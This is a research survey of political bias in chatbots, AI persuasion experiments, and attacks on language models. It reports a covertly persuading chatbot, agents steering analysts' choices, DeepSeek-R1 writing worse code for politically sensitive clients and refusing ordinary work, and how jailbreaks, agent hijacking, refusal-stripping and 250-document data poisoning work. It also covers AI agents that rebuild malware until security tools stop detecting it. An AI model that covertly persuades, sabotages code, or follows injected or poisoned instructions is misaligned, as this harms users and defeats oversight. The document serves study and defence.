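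*Echoes of Power* (Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela, 2025) put 50 questions in English to the free web versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1, after asking each chatbot to predict how far American and Chinese views would diverge on each question. ChatGPT expected strong or extreme divergence on 30 questions and DeepSeek on 25, although DeepSeek would not rate 12 of the others. The chatbots' answers were much closer than these predictions suggested. Both rejected the phrase "Chinese virus" and said that the United States had supported dictatorships in Latin America.

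The differences between ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's answers were often in what they added. Both models' answers included the point that much of the world regards Russia's war in Ukraine as an act of aggression, but DeepSeek added China's official position unprompted. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered no, while DeepSeek explained the government's own concept of democracy before mentioning that most Western analysts disagree. On some questions, DeepSeek's answer was closer to the American view than ChatGPT's. ChatGPT answered that the Taliban had won the war in Afghanistan, while DeepSeek answered that there was no clear victory in the traditional sense and listed the goals that the United States had achieved.

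The prediction was about two governments, but the answers came from two chatbots, so the gap between the prediction and the answers mainly shows that neither chatbot simply repeats its government's views. DeepSeek also refused to answer six questions, including whether Taiwan belongs to China. The two chatbots would probably have differed most on these questions, which have no score.

For *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Grok, DeepSeek and the French model Mistral rate six world leaders thousands of times on a scale from 1 to 5 over three days in March 2025. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other three models did, and higher still in simplified Chinese. But on average it rated him no higher than the other leaders, and it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron above him. It gave Taiwan and Japan the highest ratings among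 places. Whether DeepSeek favours China therefore depends on whether one compares it with other models or compares Xi with other leaders.

The Western models showed little bias towards their home countries' leaders or their owners' views either. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. Both American models rated Donald Trump, then president, below neutral. Grok was very positive about Zelensky while its owner, Elon Musk, was criticising him.

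Newer tests with more models had similar results. *PowerBench* (2026) gave 24 models requests in which one country would gain power, sometimes at another's expense, and swapped the countries around. American and Chinese models were both biased against the United States taking power from other countries, and in favour of it gaining power when nobody lost. The researchers had expected the bias to follow the developer's nationality. The Oxford paper *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), which varied only the language of the prompt, also found that the ranking of countries was broadly the same whichever model answered.

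The best evidence for a home bias comes from *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026), which compared the base version of seven small open-weight models, straight from pretraining, with the finished chat version. Each model read about incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and had to choose which side had acted more justifiably. Each country took a turn as the aggressor. Bladon and Bent report preferences as log-odds, where 0 means an even choice. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China, which is close to even. The chat version scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour ($e^{2.91}\approx 18.4$).

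In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction one would expect from its developer's country. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. If each direction were a coin toss, a split at least that lopsided would occur one time in eight. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger support, with a probability of about 3 per cent, but Qwen's shift was by far the largest. Qwen was also the only Chinese chat model that ended up clearly favouring China. The other three ended up close to neutral or against China.

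Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias comes from post-training rather than pretraining data. This seems to contradict Waight and colleagues, who made Llama 2 more favourable to Beijing by pretraining it on scripted news. However, Waight and colleagues gave all their versions the same post-training before testing them, and a bias from pretraining may only show once a model has learned to answer as an assistant. Bladon and Bent concede that their base models could hold biases that a choice between A and B does not bring out. They also asked models to choose sides in an invented border clash, which requires a judgement, while Waight and colleagues asked about the Chinese government, which a model can describe from text it has read. Developers who want a neutral model would do well to check both pretraining and post-training.

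### Models adapted for a language community

A country that does not want to depend on foreign developers' choices can train an open-weight model further on its own language. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested the common assumption that a model adapted for a community will also take its side in a dispute. They compared Google's Gemma 3 with three models built from it. Lapa is for Ukrainian users, Saiga is for Russian users, and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT made MamayLM to give Ukraine its own model. Since all four share the same base, the differences between them come from the later training.

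The test covered ten disputes from the war. For each, the model had to divide 100 per cent of probability between a position based on documented history and one from Russian propaganda, such as the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime. Kamińska and Klynina asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, both as an analytical task in which the model played a neutral historian and ranked the arguments, and as a quick, conversational question.

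In Russian, with the analytical prompt, Saiga gave the documented positions an average of 78 per cent, MamayLM 77.5, Gemma 70 and Lapa 50.5. The Ukrainian-oriented Lapa treated the two sides as about equally credible overall, and rated the Russian claim more likely on six of the ten disputes. The gap was widest on the supposed Nazi regime, where Lapa gave the documented position 30 per cent and Saiga gave it 95. Both models listed much the same facts, including the poor election results of Ukraine's far right, but Saiga's answer labelled the Russian arguments propaganda and marked them down, while Lapa's presented them as legitimate points of historical debate.

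Kamińska and Klynina suspect that Lapa's developers trained it mostly on literature and everyday language, while Saiga's Russian material probably included decades of argument over these same claims, including rebuttals. They infer this from the answers and did not examine the training data. They call the result a "Fine-Tuning Paradox", but MamayLM, which is also meant for Ukraine, resisted the Russian claims as well as Saiga did with this prompt. The finding is better read as a warning about Lapa, and about trusting a model's label, than as a rule about Ukrainian models.

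Some answers barely depended on who had adapted the model. All four models gave 75 per cent to the documented position on Crimea's annexation when asked in Russian with the analytical prompt, and Lapa gave at least 60 per cent to the documented position on the atrocities in Bucha in every language and format. Kamińska and Klynina think this is because international bodies have documented these events so thoroughly that later training cannot easily outweigh the record.

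### Leading questions

The style of prompt mattered nearly as much as the model. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma gave the documented position, that they are, 35 per cent in the analytical version and 75 per cent in the conversational one. The longer, analytical answer concluded that the evidence for a distinct nation was much stronger, then gave it the lower number. The model may have attached its two percentages to the wrong positions. A program that collected only the numbers from that answer would have recorded Gemma as agreeing with the Kremlin. MamayLM had scored well above the average of the four models in Russian, but it fell to about that average when the question became conversational.

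Neither of those prompts suggested an answer. People often ask questions that do, but there is little evidence on how much such questions change models' answers, partly because NewsGuard published no separate rate for them in 2025.

In a more extreme test, Chang and colleagues assigned GPT-4o and DeepSeek an opinion of a leader, rated from 1 to 5 by how favourable it was, and then asked how far the models agreed with false statements about that leader. The more favourable the assigned opinion, the more both models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as a story that Putin had knelt before Xi in Moscow. GPT-4o's agreement with hostile falsehoods changed much less, and DeepSeek's did not change at all for those about Xi and Macron. The researchers suggest that safeguards against abusive content block attacks on a leader but let praise through, which would make it easier to get flattering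 propaganda than hostile propaganda from a chatbot. However, a model that answers in line with an opinion it has just been assigned is partly following instructions, so a user who merely writes as an admirer of Xi would probably have less effect.

To detect this kind of problem, Bladon and Bent asked which country had acted more justifiably and then, about the same incident, which had acted less justifiably. A model with a real preference should name a different country each time. Only 31 of their 79 scenarios passed a strict version of this test, which required the answer to flip in at least 70 per cent of the combinations of model and language. In the other 48, the models too often reacted to the wording or to the order of the countries. An audit that asked only one of the two questions would have counted those reactions as political bias.

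### A neutral baseline

Each of these experiments measures a difference, and its size depends on the baseline. With GPT-5, a proposal in Chupilkin's experiment scores 13.9 points lower when China supports it than when the United States does. The experiment has no version in which nobody supports the policy, so it cannot show how much of that gap is a penalty for China and how much is a bonus for the United States. The models' reasons suggest both, since DeepSeek also wrote that "EU support adds credibility".

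Kamińska and Klynina measure each model's drift against the average of all four. On the analytical prompt in Russian, Gemma scores one point above that average, but only because Lapa lowers it. Without Lapa, the average is about 75, and the same answers put Gemma five points below it.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) presents a model with possible violations of international law, such as war crimes or aggression, and has it classify the act, rate its seriousness and defend each side in turn. The test then swaps the countries. Some pairs are in real conflicts, some are in no notable conflict, and some are invented as a control. If a model treats two invented countries differently, the cause must be something in the scenario's wording, and researchers can allow for that when they examine the real pairs.

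Identical treatment is the right standard only when the events are identical by design, not for questions about real events. If two armies have different records of shelling hospitals, a model, like a good analyst, should find the same accusation more believable against the army with the worse record. A model with a perfect symmetry score might therefore be ignoring evidence.

### Models as judges

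Researchers often use a language model to score answers because people take a long time to read thousands of them. Pacheco and colleagues had ChatGPT and DeepSeek rate how strongly their own answers disagreed with each other, without telling them whose answers they were. DeepSeek could not score 12 of the 50 pairs. It had refused to answer six of the questions, and for the other six, ChatGPT's answer triggered the filter on DeepSeek's website when the researchers pasted it in. As a result, only one model or neither scored the most sensitive questions.

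Chupilkin's results give another reason for caution about using models as judges. A model whose score changes by 14 or 35 points when it sees a country's name may also rate an answer differently if it can tell which country's model wrote it. Researchers can hide the name, but a phrase like "whole-process people's democracy" reveals the origin. To deal with this, Waight and colleagues checked their AI judges against human raters, whereas CEIAS relied on Claude's scores alone. Automatic measures may also disagree with each other. On the question about Ukraine, a program that compares the meaning of texts found the two chatbots' answers quite different, while ChatGPT, the only judge of that pair, rated the disagreement as low. Both measures could be right, since the answers agreed about the invasion but emphasised different things.

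Nearly all of these studies, like the propaganda audits, are limited by their small sets of questions. Chupilkin used two policies, and Kamińska and Klynina based their findings on ten disputes from one war.

The results also age quickly. The models that Chang and colleagues tested in March 2025 are long out of date, and Chupilkin describes his own figures as properties of his test, not stable features of the models. A company can also fix a particular gap. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, 15 of 17 models took inconsistent positions on Taiwan in Chinese and English, but GPT-5.2 got a perfect score in both languages. Other patterns last longer. When Messing repeated the main tests from the state media study on newer models, the link between press freedom and favourable answers was still there. Old percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots, but the published prompts make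 it easy to ask each new model the same questions.

### Whether slanted answers change minds

A slant in a chatbot's answers matters to a government mostly if it changes what people think or do. Language models can persuade people. In four experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared AI systems with humans at persuading strangers by text, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Three of the experiments were about British policy issues. On these, the AI moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political. Members of the public managed 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9 and elite debaters, four of them world champions, 8.3. The fourth experiment was about donating to Save the Children, and there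 the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers.

The AI won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. A chatbot that had picked up a government's false claims would therefore be almost as persuasive as one that hadn't.

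When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

Companies' choices also matter. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

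All of these experiments put people in conversations designed solely to persuade them. The slants described so far in this field take other forms, such as a warmer adjective or an unrequested paragraph about Chinese policy. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment closer to that situation, in which 3,160 people were given a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

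The covert effect is close to zero. If the three groups were about the same size, two of them would typically differ by about 0.04 standard deviations by chance alone, though comparing each person with their own earlier view reduces that difference. The 21 points also need some discounting, because if they faded as fast as the effect Hackenburg and colleagues measured, about 3 would remain after some months.

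Secrecy seems to help a chatbot persuade people. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) changed only what users were told, and found that warning them that a chatbot meant to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 British policy issues tested, by at least 2 points on each. So the covert chatbot probably did badly because it had so few chances to make its case. It slipped in arguments when a topic happened to arise, while the other chatbot spent a whole conversation on the topic.

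Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not appeared in the real world. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also argues that real influence will be harder to achieve than laboratory results suggest. But the absence of visible effects is weak evidence when the effect is only a point or two, because no election result could reveal a shift that small.

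People may be easier to sway when they have no settled opinion and are using the model to get work done. The Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel, in *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, reports an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to evaluate an advice programme for farmers. They made four choices of method, each between two defensible options, and a coin toss secretly decided which option their AI agent would argue for. They chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no influence. Analysts who already had a view dropped it 60 per cent of the time if the agent opposed it, but 6 per cent of the time if the agent agreed. At the end, 52 per cent thought the final recommendation was more their own than the AI's, but the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as the others.

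The agents had less effect on the final decision, whether to extend the programme. When the agent recommended an extension, 54 per cent of analysts supported it, compared with 36 per cent when the agent advised against it. By then the analysts had results and a threshold to apply, although the agent had helped choose the methods that produced those results. Anthropic deliberately gave the agents strong leanings and warns that everyday influence may be weaker. It sells the tool, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

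## Attacks that make a model behave differently

The slants described so far affect anyone who asks a similar question. An attacker usually wants something more specific, such as an answer the developer has forbidden or someone else's file. What they can get depends on which part of the system they can reach.

| Attack | What the attacker must reach | What goes in | What changes | What limits it |
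|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The prompt | A request phrased to get past the safeguards | The model helps with something it should refuse | It works only in the attacker's own conversation, and a provider can filter replies and close accounts |
| Prompt injection | A page, email or file that the model will read | Instructions addressed to the model | The model does the attacker's task during somebody else's work | The model has to read the material and have the permissions that the task needs |
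| Data poisoning | The training data | Text that teaches a behaviour | Every copy may show the behaviour, sometimes only after a trigger | The text has to survive filtering, and the behaviour has to survive post-training |
| Altered weights | A downloaded copy of the model | Further training, or direct changes to the weights | Refusals disappear | It affects only that copy and its descendants, and outsiders cannot do it to a closed model |

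Jailbreaks and altered weights serve the person using the model, while prompt injection and poisoning harm users who have done nothing unusual and may never notice.

### Jailbreaks

Post-training makes a model likely to refuse a harmful request but cannot guarantee it, so an attacker who keeps rewording the request may find a version the training did not cover. How often this works varies greatly between models. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

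CAISI is not neutral. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate "adversary" models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented its DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". But its later results fit that message less well. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covers an open-weight model from Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China. The testers gave the model 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

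However, GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a web browser. The requests stated no malicious purpose, so the testers needed no jailbreak. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also attempted such work when CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested it that month. Refusing these requests would hinder security staff, who build the same attacks to test their own systems. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, safeguards on Claude models blocked part of the investigation, and Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

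In the July comparison, CAISI tested the American models with their providers' outer filters on and the Chinese models without any filters, as someone who had downloaded them would run them. The results therefore show what a user of each product would face, but not how much of the gap comes from how the companies trained their models.

### Prompt injection

A chatbot that follows the wrong instructions can do limited damage if it only talks, but an agent, which can also use software, may be able to send emails, run programs or open private files. CAISI calls prompt injection against agents "agent hijacking", and lists emails, websites and code repositories among the places where attackers can leave instructions. The attack is possible because the user's request and the material the agent reads end up in the same text, and the model has to work out which parts to treat as commands.

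In CAISI's 2025 test, agents that ran on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. They sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details, all in a simulation.

According to the 2026 assessment, each model in the test works in a simulated office, where testers hide attacks in invented emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model and situation, the testers used one set of scenarios to find the strongest of 31 published attacks, then measured that attack on another set. Using the same scenarios for both would have made an attack that succeeded by luck look stronger than it was.

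None of the published attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. However, a developer can train a model against published attacks, so CAISI also used a program that kept searching for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones, though this test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the instructions. Testing only with known attacks can make a model look much safer than it is. In early 2025, CAISI tested agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that attacks tailored to the model succeeded far more often than known ones.

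Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker, who can usually try again at little cost. If an injection works once in 100 attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

or 63 per cent. An agent that reads thousands of outside emails a week could face that many attempts. Its owner can reduce the damage by limiting its permissions, since an agent that cannot send files outside the organisation cannot be made to leak them that way.

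### Altered weights

Somebody who has a model's weights can get past its safeguards without finding the right wording. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's next model between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and sells only closed models.

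The two ends of that range come from different attacks. According to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, a Japanese technology news report, two attacks that did not change the weights succeeded 64 and 92 per cent of the time. The 100 per cent figure came from a copy whose weights the researchers had altered to suppress refusals, which Claude's customers cannot do.

The alteration took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost about $4,400. Afterwards, the model refused only 2 to 12 per cent of harmful requests on three standard tests, but it did as well as the original on scientific questions and scored only a few per cent lower on some of the hacking tests.

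Removing a model's refusals does not give it new abilities, so the danger depends on what it could already do. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the unaltered GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on a set of browser flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners, did so in 56. CAISI considers its jailbreak tests of open-weight models a lower bound on misuse because they measure only what prompts can achieve.

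Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities also help defenders. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a similar argument in a July letter against banning open weights, according to CBS News.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning is harder to arrange because the attacker has to influence a model that somebody else is still building. Size once seemed to protect the largest models, because researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. With billions or trillions of tokens of training data, that would be an enormous amount of text.

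Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. They pretrained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), giving larger models more text, as is normal. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger appeared. They trained 72 models in total, three for each of 24 combinations of settings.

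The researchers measured the effect by comparing how unpredictable each model's text was with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 on their scale meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for models of every size, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents.

### Why a fixed count matters

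Suppose that the attack did require a fixed share *s* of the training data. If the data contain *T* tokens and an average poisoned document contains *L*, the attacker needs

$$N=\frac{sT}{L}$$

documents. In this experiment *L* was about 1,680. The smallest model normally trained on about 12 billion tokens, so 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of its data. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, and the same share of those would have been

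$$N=\frac{0.000035\times 260{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}680}\approx 5{,}400$$

documents. In fact 250 were enough, although they made up only 0.00016 per cent of the data.

| Training text | Documents needed if the share mattered | Documents that sufficed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | About 5,400 | 250 |
| 6.3 trillion tokens, the size of CulturaX | About 131,000 | Unknown |

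If the pattern holds for larger models, adding clean text gives a developer little protection. Collecting more web pages may help the attacker by creating more opportunities to insert malicious text. But the experiment stopped at 260 billion tokens, and leading developers train on far more.

The 250 documents also have to get through the developer's filters. If only one planted page in 100 got through, the attacker would need to publish 25,000. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of a typical public training set. This share is about 1,700 times the one that was enough in the 13-billion-parameter model.

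### From gibberish to political views

The researchers chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure and does little harm. In its account of the study, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours, but Souly and colleagues also tested two other behaviours. In one experiment, a trigger made a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In the other, they poisoned the later training of Llama 3.1 8B so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the team increased the clean examples for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000.

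A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to teach a model to respond to an invented trigger, because no other documents mention it. Opinions about Taiwan or the war in Ukraine are different, because an enormous number of documents already discuss these subjects, and many contradict whatever an attacker adds. The Pravda network publishes more than 250 articles an hour, but an hour's output is not necessarily enough to change a model's view of Ukraine.

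An attacker who wants to spread propaganda faces a trade-off. A rare trigger is easy to teach a model, but ordinary users will almost never type it. A common one, such as a president's name, would reach many people but is harder to teach because the training data contains so much other text about the president. The attacker could get around this by hiding a rare trigger in a page that a chatbot is likely to read, but that would require a second successful attack.

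Two experiments come closer to political influence. In one, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, which had seen very little Chinese before, extra training on scripted news, using about 25 times as many documents as the gibberish experiment. In the other, a 2023 study cited by Souly and colleagues, about 100 poisoned examples made T5, an older Google model, treat chosen words and phrases as negative. This suggests that a model might need few examples to learn hostility to a name. But those examples were in the data for later training, which a developer selects or buys, and a propagandist with a website cannot easily add to that data.

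It is also unclear whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive until the model's release. Souly and colleagues did not put their models through realistic post-training. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. One earlier study found that gibberish backdoors survived post-training, but its largest models had 7 billion parameters and were trained on less text than is usual for their size. Another found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but the researchers had not planted them during pretraining.

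### Finding a hidden trigger

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Trying every possibility is hopeless. If the trigger consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000, there are

$$200{,}000^3=8\times10^{15}$$

candidates, and a tester who tried a million of them every second would need about 250 years. Getting close may not help either. In the German experiment, the models usually continued in English when the researchers gave them a similar but incorrect trigger.

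Developers can search the training data before they use it, and search the finished model for signs of a trigger. Souly and colleagues think the defender has an advantage, since the attacker must choose the documents before the defender examines them. But they also cite a 2025 method that teaches a model a secret response without including that response in the training text, so a filter for suspicious content could miss it. They call for defences that work even when only a few hundred documents are poisoned, and for research on more complex backdoors, such as one that makes an agent take harmful actions in a particular setting.

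Outsiders who download an open-weight model can examine its weights and test it as much as they like, but they usually cannot see its training data, which might contain the trigger in plain text. A developer who wanted to hide a backdoor would have no reason to publish that data.

### Insecure code and sensitive subjects

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known example of a political detail changing how a model does an unrelated job. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied one line of its standing instructions that had no bearing on the code. The line might mention a client in the United States, Tibet or Taiwan, or one run by Uyghurs or by Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. With 121 versions of the line and five attempts at each task, the model gave 30,250 answers, and another language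 model scored how secure they were. The other model agreed with a human reviewer about which code was vulnerable in 91 per cent of a sample of 85.

CrowdStrike found that 27.2 per cent of a DeepSeek model's answers had serious flaws when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, compared with the usual 19 per cent. It tested the downloaded weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app cannot explain the difference.

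The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the line produced 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent means 68 flawed answers, compared with about 48 without the line. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors if the answers are independent, and among some 120 other versions, one or two would probably show an increase that large by chance. CrowdStrike found significant increases for several versions that mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong. This pattern is stronger evidence, because chance would not favour subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

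In a follow-up, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. Every version had severe flaws, and in the company's main example anyone could open the administrators' page without logging in. Websites for a football fan club had milder flaws. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time, sometimes after planning the whole program in its written reasoning.

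CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that someone deliberately trained the model to give Beijing's opponents bad code. That would also be an odd method of sabotage, because nearly three-quarters of the answers for the Tibetan client had no serious flaw, and a competent reviewer could find the flaws in the rest.

CrowdStrike suggests that R1's insecure code may be a side effect of training it to follow official political positions. The training may have taught R1 to associate certain names with something bad, and this association may have spread to its code. Researchers call this kind of effect, where narrow training in one behaviour causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas, emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike did not test its explanation, which would require comparing versions of the model with and without the political training.

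The problem may carry over to other models. CrowdStrike found that a smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed the same tendencies more strongly. But Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that CTGT, an American company that builds customised models, trained a model on DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers and did not find the same censorship in it. CTGT tested political answers rather than code, and the two companies started with different DeepSeek models.

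### Who is responsible

If a DeepSeek model writes insecure code for a Tibetan client, the code looks the same whether DeepSeek planned the behavior, an outsider planted it through the training data, or nobody intended it.

Even a behaviour that depends on a trigger is not necessarily an attack. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, censored its answers heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. This resembles a backdoor because a feature of the input triggers the behaviour, but anyone who asks in Chinese can see it, and China's rules for chatbots are an obvious explanation.

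Weak resistance to hijacking is also poor evidence of intent, because DeepSeek may have spent less effort on security than its American competitors. GLM-5.2's better results show that a Chinese developer can build a more resistant model. This is evidence against a general policy of releasing weak models, but it reveals little about DeepSeek's reasons.

American officials also fear that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors that could send users' information abroad. Semafor reports that nobody has produced solid evidence of this. This is only modest reassurance, since even a careful test would probably miss a backdoor that has a rare trigger.

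Comparing models can narrow down the cause of a harmful behaviour. If the behaviour came from widely copied web pages, models from several developers that trained on those pages might show it too. Western models almost always wrote the code that R1 refused to write for Falun Gong, so R1's refusals probably came from DeepSeek's own training. This comparison does not show whether anyone at DeepSeek also wanted R1 to write worse code for Tibetans.

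## States that use foreign models for spying and influence

A government can gain from a foreign model without hijacking it, because its officials or contractors can open an account and ask for help. The strongest public models are American, and a subscription costs very little compared with the pay of the programmers, translators and analysts whose work it can partly replace. Anthropic does not serve users in Russia, China or Iran, but some get access through foreign phone numbers, resellers or virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location.

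When a state uses a model run by a company in a rival country, that company can read the conversations, refuse requests and close the account. Users also give the company evidence about themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes Iranian propagandists who hid their location with VPNs but repeatedly told Claude their location, employer and job.

The September report covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including rivals' attempts to copy Claude through distillation. Apart from one distillation case, the activity involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos.

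### Espionage

The most serious spying case involves a group that Anthropic's evidence ties to Midnight Blizzard. The US government has linked Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Russia's embassy in Washington had no immediate comment.

The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. It also sought the private messages of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out from the kit how the system was built and who supplied its parts, and identifying a product the maker had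 not yet announced.

AI agents did much of the routine work, and people chose the targets. Some agents checked whether security products had recognised the group's malware. If they had, other agents changed and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. Identifying malware used to slow attackers down because somebody had to write a replacement. Anthropic argues that this kind of automation shifts the burden from attackers to defenders, "at least in theory". The argument applies to defences that recognise known code. Software that watches for suspicious behaviour, such as a program copying a whole mailbox at night, should be harder to evade by rewriting the malware.

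Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. According to The Verge Today, the attackers used Claude to automate about 30 attacks on companies and governments, and AI did up to 80 or 90 per cent of the work. Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people stepped in only at a few points, to approve the next step or question a result. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that the targets included banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that the attackers breached a small number of them.

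### Propaganda

Four people who produced material for Russian state media used Claude for editorial work. One, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, gave it Moldovan and Romanian news, polling data and opposition politicians' posts, and got back articles in Russian. Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti published the results, and other outlets repeated them, so a reader checking a story would find several apparently separate reports. The former editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

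Another user wrote articles in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik. An employee of a state broadcaster prepared captions, headlines and scripts, at least one of which aired. In a case connected to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

Anthropic found one Telegram post that matched Claude's text and had about 2,000 views, but it cannot tell how much of these Russian state outlets' output went through Claude. The outlets already had audiences, whereas most of Anthropic's other influence cases involve networks of invented newspapers and fake accounts. Scripted Chinese news got into training data by being republished, and some of Claude's sentences may enter later models' training data the same way, as Russian state media.

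### Surveillance

A Claude subscriber built a national surveillance system for Mali, called Lakana 360. Anthropic thinks the subscriber was probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, working with the state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It can recognise people by voice when they change SIM cards, and it flags those who use encryption.

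Malian law requires a court order before the authorities can get some of these records. At the consultant's request, the software no longer required one to write a dossier on any phone number. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented cases in which Malian security services detained or abducted journalists and opposition figures.

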